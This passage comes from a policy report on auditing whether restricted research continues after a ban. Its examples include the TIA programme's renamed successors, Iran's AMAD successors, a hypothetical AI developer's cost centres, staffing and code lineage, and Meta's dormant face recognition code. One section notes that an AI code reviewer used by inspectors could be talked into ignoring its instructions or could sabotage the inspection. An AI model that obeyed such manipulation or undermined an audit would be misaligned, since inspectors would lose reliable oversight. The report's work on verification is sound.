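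| Advanced Sensor/Strike Battle Manager, never part of TIA | JAGUAR | DARPA's note of the old name | Ordinary renaming |
| Classified line, planned at $56.5 million | The same line at $47.8 million | Timing | No sign of a transfer |
| Hicks as a DARPA contractor | Hicks's signalling contract | Supplier and sponsor | Unrelated |

The evidence that the work continued is strong, mainly because of Sharkey's email, but the evidence of concealment is weaker. The National Journal wrote that the names changed "apparently" to hide the projects' identities. That is an inference, and not an obvious one for Topsail, since a genoa is also a sail. Swedenburg's reminder could be an instruction to mislead people or an accurate statement of the programme's legal position. Salon's *The names have been changed to protect the guilty* repeated the findings but relied on the National Journal, so it isn't independent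 confirmation.

Both successors may have been short-lived. The magazine couldn't establish whether Basketball was still running in 2006, and a spokesman for the Rome laboratory said Topsail was being cancelled for lack of funds.

### Whether the exception made it lawful

Basketball and Topsail were components that DARPA had developed and another part of the government was paying for. Section 8131 covered such funding, so they would almost certainly have been illegal without the exception.

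But the exception fits them fairly well. Genoa II was a collaboration tool for intelligence analysts working on terrorism, and ARDA did research for the intelligence agencies. The point was also discussed openly in Congress, where Senator Daniel Inouye said on 25 September 2003 that the negotiators had agreed to let the classified effort continue, according to Secrecy News' *TIA Terminated, But NIMD Lives On* (2003). The Pentagon's Inspector General later wrote that section 8131 had ended funding for "the majority" of TIA's components, which suggests that officials never understood the ban as total.

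Some members of Congress were nevertheless unsure what they had allowed. Senator Ron Wyden had led the effort to close TIA and sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. In February 2006 he asked the director of national intelligence and the FBI director whether the projects had moved to other agencies. Both said they didn't know. Michael Hayden, who had run the NSA until the year before, asked to answer in closed session.

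The transfer was probably lawful, but confirming that would require three facts that are not public: whether the money came from the intelligence budget, whether the projects matched the description in the classified annex, and whether any deployment respected the limits on targets. An earlier act, from February 2003, may also matter. According to the Congressional Research Service, it required the Pentagon to get specific approval from Congress before transferring any TIA component to another federal agency, again with an exception for foreign intelligence directed at people outside the protected group of "US persons".

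A breach of the limit on deployment would have been the most serious. By 2006 the NSA was being criticized for monitoring the calls and emails of people in the United States without warrants. If it had used TIA tools for that, it could have been breaking the law even though ARDA's development work was lawful. The National Journal found no document showing such use, and the NSA would neither confirm nor deny anything.

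ARDA's other work is also a reason for caution. While TIA was still running, ARDA already had its own data-mining programme, Novel Intelligence from Massive Data. Anyone who noticed in 2004 that ARDA was paying for research much like TIA might have concluded that the banned programme had moved there. They would have been right about Basketball but wrong about Novel Intelligence from Massive Data.

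### Matching old and new descriptions

When names and numbers change, the description of the work may still give it away, because people who write budgets and contracts like to reuse old text. Software can look for this in thousands of documents. A simple method drops words such as "of" and "to", reduces the others to their stems, and measures how much of the new description was already in the old one:

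overlap = (words the two descriptions share) ÷ (words in the new description)

Topsail's stated objective was to develop decision aids for teams of intelligence analysts and policy staff who must anticipate and pre-empt terrorist threats. Of the 16 different words that remain in the officials' original sentence, 11 also appear in the opening sentence of DARPA's description of Genoa II in the 2003 budget, an overlap of about 0.69. Officials also hoped that Topsail would make teams "faster, smarter and more 'joint'", and DARPA had promised that Genoa II would make them "faster, smarter, and more collaborative".

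A high score can also be uninformative. The University of Southern California had a $1.7 million TIA contract, and Nextgov's *USC wins Spawar pact* (2002) quotes its purpose as the "detection, classification, identification and tracking" of potential terrorists. All 13 words left in that description also appear in DARPA's original call for proposals, which EPIC (2003) reprinted. The overlap is 1.0, but it shows only that the contract came out of that call, as did 25 other approved projects. The university's own project was titled "Just-In-Case Just-In-Time Analysis".

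The usual correction is to give rare phrases more weight. If N is the number of descriptions in the comparison and n is the number that contain a phrase, a standard choice is

weight = ln(N ÷ n)

A phrase found in all 26 TIA projects gets a weight of ln(26/26), which is zero. A phrase found in only one gets ln(26), or about 3.3.

The National Journal treated the phrase "closed-loop, end-to-end prototype system" as a link between Basketball and the Hicks contract, but the phrase came from DARPA's call for proposals, with the two adjectives in the other order. There it described one of three topic areas, and six of the 26 approved projects appear to belong to that area. If all six repeated the phrase, its weight would be about 1.5. That would narrow the search to those six projects but not identify Hicks, so the remaining evidence has to come from the emails.

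Text matching also misses some continued work. The 2005 award notice contained no description to match, and a team that writes a new description of its work will get a low score whether or not it is trying to hide anything.

Screening large collections for rare cases also produces many false alarms. The Congressional Research Service illustrated this in its assessment of TIA with a trial of credit card fraud detection software. Researchers tested a combination of statistical methods on 500,000 transactions, 100,000 of them fraudulent. The software caught about half of the fraud and wrongly flagged about a fifth of the honest transactions, so investigators would have had to check 130,000 transactions, 80,000 of which were honest.

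Those rates are for card payments and wouldn't carry over exactly to programme descriptions, but the same calculation applies. Suppose an auditor screens 1,000 contracts, ten of which continue a banned programme. At the same error rates, the screening would find five of the ten and wrongly flag 198 others. Auditors should therefore read any contract flagged by a text match before reporting it as a finding.

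### Company accounts, subcontracts and purchases

A private AI developer publishes no budget of this kind, but its accountants keep similar records in cost centres, the internal accounts to which a company charges the staff and spending of one activity. Google employees looked at a cost centre when they suspected that work on Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, was continuing. An auditor with access to these accounts can build the same crosswalk, with managers in place of sponsors and suppliers in place of contractors.

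Suppose Larkfield's closed team spent $24 million in its last year. In the year after the order, spending on product security rises from $30 million to $36 million, and a new cost centre called "resilience testing", which pays for the Tern project, spends $11 million. Larkfield as a whole grew by 20% that year, which would account for the increase in product security but not for the new cost centre. The new cost centre's invoices also include $2 million for a contractor that used to build practice networks for the closed team, so the auditor should examine Tern first.

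That leaves $13 million of the old spending unaccounted for. Larkfield may have saved it, spent it on something unrelated, or moved it into a budget that many projects share. The auditor shouldn't try to make the two columns match, because in a growing company some combination of increases will nearly always equal the missing sum.

Subcontracts can help because subcontractors keep copies outside the organisation under investigation. When a project changes sponsor, someone has to tell the subcontractors whom to bill and what to call the work, which is why Sharkey wrote his email. The subcontractors' statements of work and invoices may show that the same tasks continued without a break. An auditor should compare the tasks and delivery dates, since a subcontractor may be doing new work for the same customer.

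Purchase records are most useful for things that only the restricted work needed. An auditor learns very little from purchases of AI chips, because nearly every project at Larkfield uses them. A renewed licence for a specialised tool, or a repeat order from a supplier that only the closed team used, is more informative. The auditor can also check the developer's records against its suppliers' records, as UN weapons inspectors did in Iraq.

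### What budgets cannot show

Legislators often approve research money in large pools. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress funded DARPA through one account for defence-wide research, and the fiscal 2003 laws that authorised and provided the money didn't identify TIA in that account. Managers can also shift smaller sums between projects during the year. In its last year, TIA's budget line ended up with $1.1 million more than DARPA had planned, while the larger budget item that contained it shrank by $1.5 million, so anyone who saw only the larger item would have wrongly concluded that TIA's funding had shrunk too.

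Classified budget lines usually give only an amount. The total for CCC-CLS makes a large transfer from TIA unlikely, but managers could have replaced one secret project with another of the same size without changing the total. The intelligence budget that paid for the permitted tools was itself secret. David Sobel, EPIC's general counsel, told IEEE Spectrum that closing the office "drives them underground", referring to the government's data-mining efforts, rather than ending them. Five years later, the National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) described its account of TIA, which relied on public sources, as "accurate but possibly incomplete".

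Shared infrastructure is the hardest to see. The organisations that tested TIA's tools supplied their own buildings, staff and data. Those costs were not in DARPA's budget before the ban, so they could continue after it. DARPA had also left working prototypes of the first Genoa with intelligence users. Running finished software costs far less than developing it, so people can keep using a programme's tools after its budget falls to zero.

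The same is true of an AI model that a developer trained before a restriction began. When projects share chips, each project's recorded spending on them also depends on how the company divides the bill. If Larkfield charges each project for chips according to its number of staff, a team of twenty pays the same whether it trains a new model every week or never trains one.

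## Staff movements, interviews and whistleblowers

A shared chip bill can hide a project, but the project still needs staff. Payroll records and organisation charts show who worked where, and staff can describe their work in interviews or as whistleblowers. If most of an officially closed team is still together under a new name, the organisation has probably kept its ability to do the restricted work. Staff records alone rarely show whether anyone is doing that work.

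### Comparing a team before and after

The auditor takes the old team's staff list from the baseline inventory and finds out where each person works now, when they moved and who manages them. Organisation charts are a quick place to start, but they are often out of date. A better way to tell who runs a team is to check who approves its hiring, spending and promotions. A manager who takes most of a closed team to a new project within a week has kept a working unit together. If the same people arrive one at a time over a year, after applying for advertised jobs, it looks more like ordinary hiring.

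Suppose Larkfield has 2,500 technical staff, and 40 of them were in the closed team. A year later the Tern project has 18 people, including 12 from the closed team. The auditor needs to know how many to expect if the old team had no special connection to the new one:

expected overlap = size of new team × (old team members in the hiring pool ÷ size of the pool)

The expected overlap depends on how many people could have filled the roles. If staff were chosen at random from all 2,500 employees, it would be 18 × 40/2,500, or about 0.3, and 12 would look damning. But a security project needs people with particular skills. If only 100 people at Larkfield had those skills, including the 40 from the closed team, the expected overlap would be 18 × 40/100, or 7.2. Twelve is still on the high side, but a standard significance test would overstate how unusual the overlap is, because it would treat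 each move as independent, when colleagues who work well together tend to move together and managers hire people they trust.

The auditor can learn more from what each person used to do.

| Role in the closed team | People | Now at Tern | Now in product security | Elsewhere at Larkfield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | 16 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Making models act without direction | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
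| Data, tools and infrastructure | 14 | 1 | 1 | 12 |

Product security took the people a defensive team would want. Tern took eight of the ten engineers who specialised in making models work unsupervised, which is the work the order forbids. Many projects at an AI company would want these engineers, so it is surprising that most of them went to one project. This doesn't prove that Tern is restricted work, but it gives the auditor a good reason to test the model.

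The problem of shared specialists is worse across the industry. Scher estimates that the people who could advance frontier AI number in the thousands or tens of thousands. Inspectors could feasibly track a group that small, but its size also means that almost any serious lawful project will employ somebody from a restricted one. Scher also expects AI systems to do a growing share of the research, perhaps all of it. A project that once needed forty engineers might then continue with three or four, and a staff comparison would make it look as if the team had broken up.

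Outsiders have no staff list, so they have to use job advertisements, papers and patents. An advertisement can show which skills a company wants long before it releases anything, although companies reuse old wording and advertise jobs they never fill. Papers and patents name people who worked together and often their employers. But patent applications normally become public 18 months after filing, so one that appears a year after a ban probably describes work done before the ban. Academic papers can be nearly as slow, so the investigator has to establish when the work was done rather than when it was published.

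### Iran's AMAD Plan and its successors

Iran's nuclear weapons research is probably the best-documented case of specialists staying together while their organisation changed its name. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, reconstructed this history largely from information that member states supplied.

According to the IAEA (2011), the work began in the late 1980s at a Physics Research Centre in Tehran. By the early 2000s it had moved into the AMAD Plan, whose executive officer was Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. Senior officials ordered a halt in late 2003, but staff stayed on to write up their results. The organisation then cleaned or disposed of its equipment and workplaces. Some activities later resumed. Fakhrizadeh ran a new defence research body called SADAT, became head of Malek Ashtar University of Technology in 2008, and merged SADAT's centres into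 the university. By February 2011 he was leading the Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research (SPND, from its Farsi initials).

SADAT had at least seven research centres, which worked openly on subjects with conventional military uses. Some of these subjects also had possible nuclear uses. The centres borrowed university laboratories and students, so some of the people doing the work may never have heard of AMAD.

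The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) concluded that before the end of 2003, Iran had an organisational structure suitable for coordinating work relevant to a nuclear explosive device. Some activities took place after 2003, but not as part of a coordinated effort. They included computer modelling of a nuclear explosive device between 2005 and 2009, which the agency described as incomplete and fragmented. None of the work went beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some relevant skills, and the agency had no credible indications of such work after 2009.

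SPND appeared more than a year after the last relevant work that the agency could credibly identify. Anyone who treated Fakhrizadeh's leadership of SPND as proof would have concluded that the weapons programme was still running in 2011. Employing people who might know how to make nuclear weapons doesn't breach the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids Iran to make them.

The IAEA left much unresolved. Iran denied that the AMAD Plan existed as part of a weapons programme, although it confirmed a significant proportion of what the inspectors knew about the organisations involved. The agency recorded the founding of SPND but made no finding about what its staff did there. Iran also refused to discuss some of its explosives modelling, saying it was for conventional weapons. The agency had acknowledged in 2011 that it understood the years after 2003 less well than those before, so its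 lack of "credible indications" partly reflects its limited information.

The US government put more weight on SPND's staff. In March 2019 it sanctioned 31 people and organisations linked to SPND, which had employed as many as 1,500 people, according to The Iran Primer's *U.S. Sanctions Iranians Linked to Nuclear Program*. In a briefing reproduced in Iran Watch's *Senior Administration Officials on Iran* (2019), one official said the names had changed since the early 2000s but the key leaders and experts had stayed. Another called SPND a way to "keep the gang together". But when a reporter asked whether SPND was still doing illegal weapons work, neither official said that it was. They described dual-use research that Iran could easily turn back to weapons, and conceded that some of it might be useful for other purposes.

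Using an archive that Israel had taken from Iran, the Institute for Science and International Security (2018) argued that Iran's weapons programme had continued after 2003, and that managers had favoured work they could explain as civilian or as ordinary military research. On this account, US intelligence was wrong when it concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted the programme.

The disagreement has lasted partly because "successor" can refer to an organisation or to its work. In May 2025, the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Sanctions Related to Iranian Nuclear-Related Research with Potential Military Applications* called SPND the "direct successor organization" to the old weapons programme. Earlier that year, the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had told senators that Iran's supreme leader had not reauthorised the programme he suspended in 2003 (quoted in *US Intelligence Says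 Iran Is 'Not Building a Nuclear Weapon'*). Both statements can be true. Also in May, the IAEA found no evidence of a current illicit programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*.

Keeping the staff mattered because it would have made a restart quicker. Pompeo (2020), in *Constraining Iranian Nuclear Scientists*, pointed out that Iran had kept AMAD's records as well as its scientists. If a regulator wants to prevent a restart, the restriction has to cover retained staff and records explicitly. Larkfield's order doesn't, so the company broke no rule by keeping its engineers.

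### When specialists stop publishing

Researchers sometimes reveal secret work when they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, then serving in the armed forces, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons, and wrote to Stalin. He was right, and the Soviet authorities recalled him from the front in 1943.

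Flerov was unusually well placed to notice because he had helped discover spontaneous fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei without an outside trigger. He also had a stake in the answer, since he was pressing colleagues to revive the stalled Soviet programme, according to a biography by the Nuclear Museum. Soviet intelligence provided further evidence, having learned of the British and American work shortly after June 1941, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg in *Bomb Geographies*. According to an archive's summary of a letter by the physicist Igor Kurchatov, both the scientists and the intelligence reports prompted Stalin to start a small weapons programme.

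After a ban, a halt in publication is harder to interpret than it was for Flerov, because researchers who obey the ban also stop publishing on the subject. AI companies also withhold research for commercial reasons. A group that stayed employed together but also stopped publishing on related subjects that are still lawful would be more suspicious, though the reason might just be a new manager who prefers not to publish.

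Published papers can be more useful evidence than missing ones. The IAEA found wording and measurements in published Iranian papers that matched secret modelling studies member states had described. Iran replied that the papers came from one person's doctoral research, and showed inspectors the thesis. The thesis could explain the papers, but not why a secret study shared their wording. The IAEA had also found two 2005 papers on fast-acting detonators, whose authors worked at Malek Ashtar University and a defence company. Fakhrizadeh took over that university three years later. The connection is real, but a university employs many people, and these detonators have uses outside nuclear weapons.

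### Interviews

Interviewers can ask about things nobody wrote down. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit, and Scher proposes something similar for AI researchers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list interviews among six largely independent ways to check compliance and note that they need little new technology. Their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on whether interviewees can lie without being caught.

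Interviewers should look for inconsistencies, because people can't reliably tell when someone is lying. They should interview people separately and ask for specifics, such as what each person was working on the week before the order and the week after, who assigned the work, and which code they opened. They can then compare the answers with one another and with the company's records. "Are you doing restricted work?" is a poor question because the engineer has to interpret the order to answer it.

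The IAEA's meetings with Iranian officials show how interviews can test a stated purpose. Iran said it had developed its fast-acting detonators to prevent accidents with explosives, and in May 2014 it listed five such accidents. The IAEA found that they didn't fit the dates and had nothing to do with the detonator programme. In October 2015 Iran listed six more. These had happened at the right time, but at least one didn't seem to involve a detonator. The inspectors could not prove what the detonators were for, but they had reason to doubt Iran's explanation.

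An interview can also establish that someone was in a place without establishing why. The IAEA met a foreign explosives expert who had spent much of his career in another country's nuclear weapons programme. It confirmed in three separate ways, including from the expert himself, that he was in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. Iran later confirmed his presence but said he had been helping to make nanodiamonds, tiny diamonds produced with explosives. In 2007, a member of a nuclear smuggling network told the agency that Iran had received design information for a nuclear explosive. By 2015, the agency had found no activity it could trace directly to that information.

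Interviews fail most obviously when managers have coached the staff or a company lawyer is in the room. They can also fail when everyone is honest, because people forget dates or never knew what their work was for. Two engineers who disagree about when a project began aren't necessarily hiding anything. Polygraph tests don't solve the problem because, as Scher notes, scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening, though the CIA and the National Security Agency require all their staff to take them.

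### Signed attestations

A regulator can also ask employees to put their answers in writing. Scher suggests that developers regularly submit statements from five or more employees in different divisions, each declaring that no restricted research is under way or planned. This follows the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law that makes chief executives and finance chiefs personally certify their company's accounts, with criminal penalties for false statements. Attestations cost almost nothing, and they make it harder for managers to let restricted work continue, because someone has to sign. Scher expects them to be ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

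A simple calculation shows why. If a fraction p of the staff know about a project, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen signatories knows is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose that only Tern's 18 staff know what it does. Then p is 18/2,500, and the chance that five signatories include one of them is under 4%. Larkfield could nearly always submit five honest signatures from people who don't know what Tern does. An even chance would require about 96 signatures. If Larkfield chooses the signatories, it can reduce the chance to zero.

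The auditor can do much better by using the baseline inventory. A random draw of five names from the closed team's old staff list has about an 85% chance of including at least one of the 12 people now at Tern. That person might still sign the attestation, either by lying or because they believe Tern falls under the order's allowance for defensive work. Honest mistakes are less likely if people attest to facts instead of legal conclusions. For example, "Since the order, I have not worked on a model that enters computer systems without human direction" is much harder to sign by mistake than "I have not done restricted research".

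### Whistleblower protection and rewards

Interviews and attestations only reach people the auditor thinks to ask. A whistleblower can report a project that no outsider knew existed, which is why Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most promising ways to find covert work. Baker and colleagues see the main uncertainty as how many people know about the covert work and how loyal they are.

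California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier AI developers who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company if they reasonably believe the developer has violated the act or that its work poses a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

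These rules fit relabelling rather badly. An engineer who recognises the old work in a new project probably isn't responsible for risk, and so would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Breaching a separate consent order, such as Larkfield's, does not in itself breach SB 53. An internal report may also reach the manager who approved the new name.

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, opened a secure channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. The EU's whistleblower directive, which protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from 2 August 2026. However, national authorities enforce most of the Act's Article 5 bans, so someone reporting a renamed emotion recognition system would usually have to go to them rather than the AI Office.

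The United States has no comparable federal protection specific to AI. The main proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. As introduced, it would protect employees and contractors who report breaches of federal law or serious dangers from AI. They could complain to the Labor Department and later sue, but the bill offers no reward. It would protect people who report relabelled work better than SB 53 does, because its coverage doesn't depend on a person's job within the company.

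According to Scher, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the sanctions collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI developer's employee might already qualify if the company had falsely told its investors that it had stopped the restricted work.

Copying the scheme into AI law would be less effective than those figures suggest. SB 53 caps fines at one million dollars, so the reward would be at most $300,000 per violation, which may not persuade a highly paid engineer to risk a career. If the penalty is an order to delete a model, there is no fine from which to pay a reward. A regulator could instead pay fixed rewards from public money, but it would then need to guard against speculative reports from people whose only evidence is that former colleagues have been reassigned.

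### Confidentiality agreements and divided projects

Most AI developers make their staff sign confidentiality agreements, but these generally can't stop someone from reporting a breach of the law to the authorities. SB 53 forbids contracts that prevent protected employees from making the disclosures it covers. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. Neither law gives a general right to talk to journalists. An agreement can still deter people who don't know about these exceptions or can't afford to test them in court.

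Classified work is harder to report. The EU directive leaves the protection of classified information to other laws, and an American with a security clearance generally has to report through official channels authorized to receive such information. An employee on the Basketball project who thought Congress had banned it could not lawfully have given classified details to a newspaper.

A whistleblowing scheme can fail even when the law protects everyone, if each group on a project knows only its own part. The alleged AMAD documents describe a Project 5 to provide uranium and a Project 111 to fit a new payload into a missile. In May 2008 the IAEA could not yet show Iran that the two were connected, and it established the link only after seeing further documents. An engineer who knew about only one of the projects could have reported it accurately without revealing a nuclear weapons programme.

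The same could happen at Larkfield if one group trained models to plan, another looked for software flaws and a third built practice networks. Members of each group would think their work was lawful, and only the few people who combined the results would have anything to report. Companies also divide projects for good reasons, such as protecting trade secrets, so the division proves little.

Regulators can reduce the problem by making the developer show every engineer the text of the restriction and tell them where to report. Scher cites as a precedent a 1973 order by the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, that all employees report activities outside the agency's charter. Staff who can see systems beyond their own project may also notice things a single team would miss, as the Google employees who tracked Dragonfly did. At Larkfield, an engineer who had read the restriction and knew that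 Tern's model was going into the same system as the flaw-finding tools would at least know what to ask.

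## Code, shipped software and model lineage

Software often contains evidence of whether a renamed project continues earlier work. A company can rename a project in its budgets and presentations within a day, but engineers rarely rename everything in the software, because other programs depend on the old names and files. A technical artefact is a trace that work leaves in code, model weights, logs, licences or shipped software. Artefacts can establish that one project reused parts of another more precisely than payroll or spending records can, but they don't establish what the new project is for.

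### What survives a change of name

| Artefact | Why it usually survives | Innocent reason for a match |
|---|---|---|
| Commit history, the log of changes to the code | Engineers use it to find out when a fault appeared | A team copied a useful old tool |
| Shared libraries | Rewriting working code takes time | Many projects use the same library |
| Configuration names | Other programs look for the old names | Nobody tidied up after the old project closed |
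| Experiment logs | Researchers compare new results with old ones | A lawful project used the old results as a yardstick |
| Licence files | The supplier's software won't run without them | The licence covers the whole company |
| Datasets | Collecting and labelling data is expensive | Both teams downloaded the same public data |
| Model weights | Training an existing model further is cheaper than starting again | Both models grew out of the same base model |

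Most software teams keep their code in Git, a program that stores every version of every file. Git gives each version an identifier calculated from the file's contents alone. Identical files in two projects therefore have the same identifier, even if one team has renamed its copy. Changing a single character produces a new identifier, so an auditor also needs software that finds near matches.

Each commit, or recorded change, has an identifier too, which depends partly on the commits before it. If someone alters an old commit, all the later identifiers change, and an auditor who recorded the latest identifier in the baseline inventory will notice. The dates in a commit are less reliable because they come from the engineer's own computer. The server's log of when each commit arrived is a better guide.

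A copied dataset is easiest to recognise by its mistakes. Two teams that label the same pictures independently should agree on most of the correct labels, so that agreement is weak evidence of copying. If both datasets label the same forty lorries as buses, one team probably copied from the other, or both copied from a third source.

### From the closed project to Tern

Suppose Larkfield's baseline inventory lists the identifier of every file in the closed project. A year later, Tern has 900 files, and 400 of them are identical to files on that list. Of those 400, 310 also appear in other Larkfield projects or in public software packages. Another 60 also appear in the product security team's code, and they mostly look for flaws in programs, which the order allows.

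The remaining 30 files appear only in the closed project and in Tern. They include a controller that gives a model the result of its last action and prompts it for the next one, so the model can keep working without a person. Tern's history starts three weeks after the order, with one commit that adds all 30 files in working condition. Engineers usually build new code over many commits, so somebody probably copied these files. The server's log will show whose account uploaded them.

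The auditor then opens Tern's experiment log, which shows that the first training run loaded weights whose identifier matches that of the last model the closed team trained. The log also shows that Tern's training runs use the controller. The auditor needs to check that use separately, because old code can stay in a project for years without anyone running it.

Staff with access to the code can do some of this tracing themselves, as the Google employees who watched changes to Dragonfly's code did.

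### AI-assisted code review

Reading the code of 500 projects would take an auditor years, and developers are reluctant to show outsiders their most valuable work. Scher proposes that an AI system screen all the code at high-risk organisations, and perhaps their experiment logs and research documents, and report only information relevant to compliance. An inspector might learn, without seeing the algorithm itself, that a file contains a new training algorithm and therefore counts as restricted research. Software companies already use automated tools to find bugs and security flaws, and Scher thinks inspectors could adapt some of them.

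Scher sees two difficulties. Inspectors need a way to confirm that the right review happens every time it should. They also need a reviewing system that does the job well, can't be talked into ignoring its instructions, and doesn't sabotage the inspection.

A reviewer that reports only its conclusions also gives inspectors little way to check them. Inspectors could measure its accuracy by mixing in files whose status they already know. Suppose it finds 45 of 50 restricted examples and wrongly flags ten of 1,000 harmless ones. Even this respectable result would mean about 2,000 false positives in a collection of 200,000 harmless files. Somebody would have to read those files, which would remove some of the secrecy that made the scheme attractive.

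The system also can't review code it doesn't receive. Inspectors can check for gaps by building the software from the reviewed code and comparing the result with what the company's computers run. This comparison works better for finished products than for research code, which may change several times a day. At Larkfield, the reviewer would also have trouble with the 60 files that Tern shares with product security, because the same flaw-finding code is lawful in one project and possibly part of a breach in the other.

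### Face recognition code in Meta's glasses app

Outsiders can examine a company's shipped software for features it never announced. A recent example is NameTag, an unreleased face recognition system for Meta's Ray-Ban and Oakley smart glasses.

In November 2021 Meta announced that it would shut down Facebook's face recognition system, which suggested names for people in users' photos, and delete more than a billion face templates, the numerical descriptions it used to recognise people. Meta kept DeepFace, the algorithm behind the system, according to *Meta’s plan to launch facial recognition while we’re distracted*, a newsletter by nicolleweeks. The company also discussed face recognition for its glasses that year but decided against it, according to Computer Weekly's *US lawmakers quiz Meta over ‘dangerous’ facial recognition plans for smart glasses*.

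In February 2026 The New York Times reported on an internal Meta memo about reviving facial recognition for its smart glasses. Engineers had considered two versions, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026). One would recognise only people already connected to the wearer on Meta's services, and the other could identify anyone with a public account on a service such as Instagram. The memo recommended launching "during a dynamic political environment", when the groups likely to object would be busy elsewhere. EPIC asked the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate, and three senators sent Meta questions.

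On 4 June, WIRED reported that the code was already in Meta AI, the phone app that works with the glasses. People had downloaded the app more than 50 million times, and the main components had been in it since January, according to Digital Trends. Users couldn't turn the feature on. Android Authority's *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (2026) noted the same day that Meta said it was still exploring the technology.

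The app contained three AI models. One found faces in an image, another cropped them, and the third converted each face into a faceprint, a series of 2,048 numbers. The app would then compare this faceprint with others stored on the phone. WIRED also found that the system would crop, index and keep the faces it failed to recognise.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, used static analysis, which means reading a program without running it, to confirm that the code was there. According to EFF, an outside researcher connected a phone to a computer and manually added a face to the app's database, and the glasses then detected that face when it came into view. This is good evidence that the recognition worked. But because the researcher supplied the face, the test doesn't show that Meta had built a database of real people or that any customer's glasses had ever identified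 anyone.

EFF called the code "active", while most reports called it dormant. The disagreement seems to be about wording, since EFF also said that Meta had not yet exposed the feature to consumers.

Meta removed the code in an update on 5 June. According to EFF, this included the recognition models, the databases and the code for "Person recognized" alerts. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta denied any connection between the timing and WIRED's story. A company might delete such code because it has dropped the project or because it wants the attention to stop. Removing the code from an app doesn't remove it from the company's servers. Investigators should save a dated copy of an app before they publish anything about it.

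### The Rank One licence

WIRED later reported that the app had also contained a licence issued to Meta by Rank One Computing, a Denver company that gets about 80% of its revenue from government customers, including the US military. The licence was still active and allowed up to 10 million face templates, according to The Next Web's *Meta face recognition for its glasses came from a Pentagon contractor*. It also covered liveness detection, which checks whether a camera is pointed at a real person rather than a photo or mask, according to Biometric Update's *Meta licensed ROC facial recognition, liveness for smart glasses project*.

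A licence file is unusually informative because it names both companies and the permitted use. An auditor could use it to ask the supplier for the contract, invoices and emails, which would show when the work began. Meta declined to tell WIRED why it had licensed the software, when the relationship started or whether it continued, and Rank One declined to comment.

But a licence alone doesn't show whether a developer used the software, or how much. The Next Web's headline gives Rank One as the source of Meta's face recognition, but the article describes the licensed software as unused alongside Meta's own system. Meta may have been comparing the two. The licence allowed up to 10 million templates, but that limit doesn't indicate how many faces Meta had stored.

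### Meta's replies and the consent laws

Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, said that the work was exploratory and that the company had made no final decision. He also wrote that Meta couldn't answer questions about how the system would work because "the feature does not exist". The software did exist, though his statement is defensible if a feature means something customers can use. PetaPixel reported that Meta declined to answer ten questions from WIRED, including whether it had already created the database of faces.

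Another spokesperson, Ryan Daniels, said that nothing had shipped to consumers and that Meta was "not building a central face database". WIRED had found that the app was designed to fetch faceprints from Meta's servers. Both could be true if, for example, the servers held a separate set of contacts for each user, but only someone with access to the servers could check.

The most important law in the case is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires a company to publish a policy on keeping and destroying biometric information, and to give people written notice and get their written consent before collecting any. Face recognition is therefore a restricted capability for Meta in Illinois. Meta has paid $650 million to settle a class action under this law over face tagging on Facebook. In 2024 it agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over allegations that it had unlawfully captured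 users' biometric data. Both settlements concern older conduct, so they are not evidence about NameTag.

In September 2026 two parents and their children, from Illinois and California, filed a proposed class action over NameTag. They allege that Meta used photographs from Facebook and Instagram to train and test the system and to produce faceprints without consent, according to Biometric Update's *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses*. The Illinois act sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the actual loss if greater. The plaintiffs also rely on California's privacy and publicity laws. A Meta spokesperson called the suit meritless and repeated that nothing had shipped to consumers, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Smart Glasses Facial Recognition* (2026).

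Dormant code does not prove that Meta broke these laws, because software that never runs on a customer's phone collects no faces there. Meta could still have broken the Illinois law if it extracted faceprints from people's photos without consent while building or testing NameTag, as the plaintiffs allege. Their evidence includes a Meta patent application that describes matching faces against profile photos, but companies often apply for patents on things they never build. Meta's training and testing records would be much better evidence than the patent application or the app.

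It is also unproven that NameTag continued the system Meta shut down in 2021. Both put names to faces, but to show that one came from the other, an examiner would have to compare DeepFace with the models in the glasses app.

### Comparing the weights of two models

A model provenance test is a statistical test of whether one AI model was derived from another. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) introduces one for examiners who have both models' weights (learned parameters).

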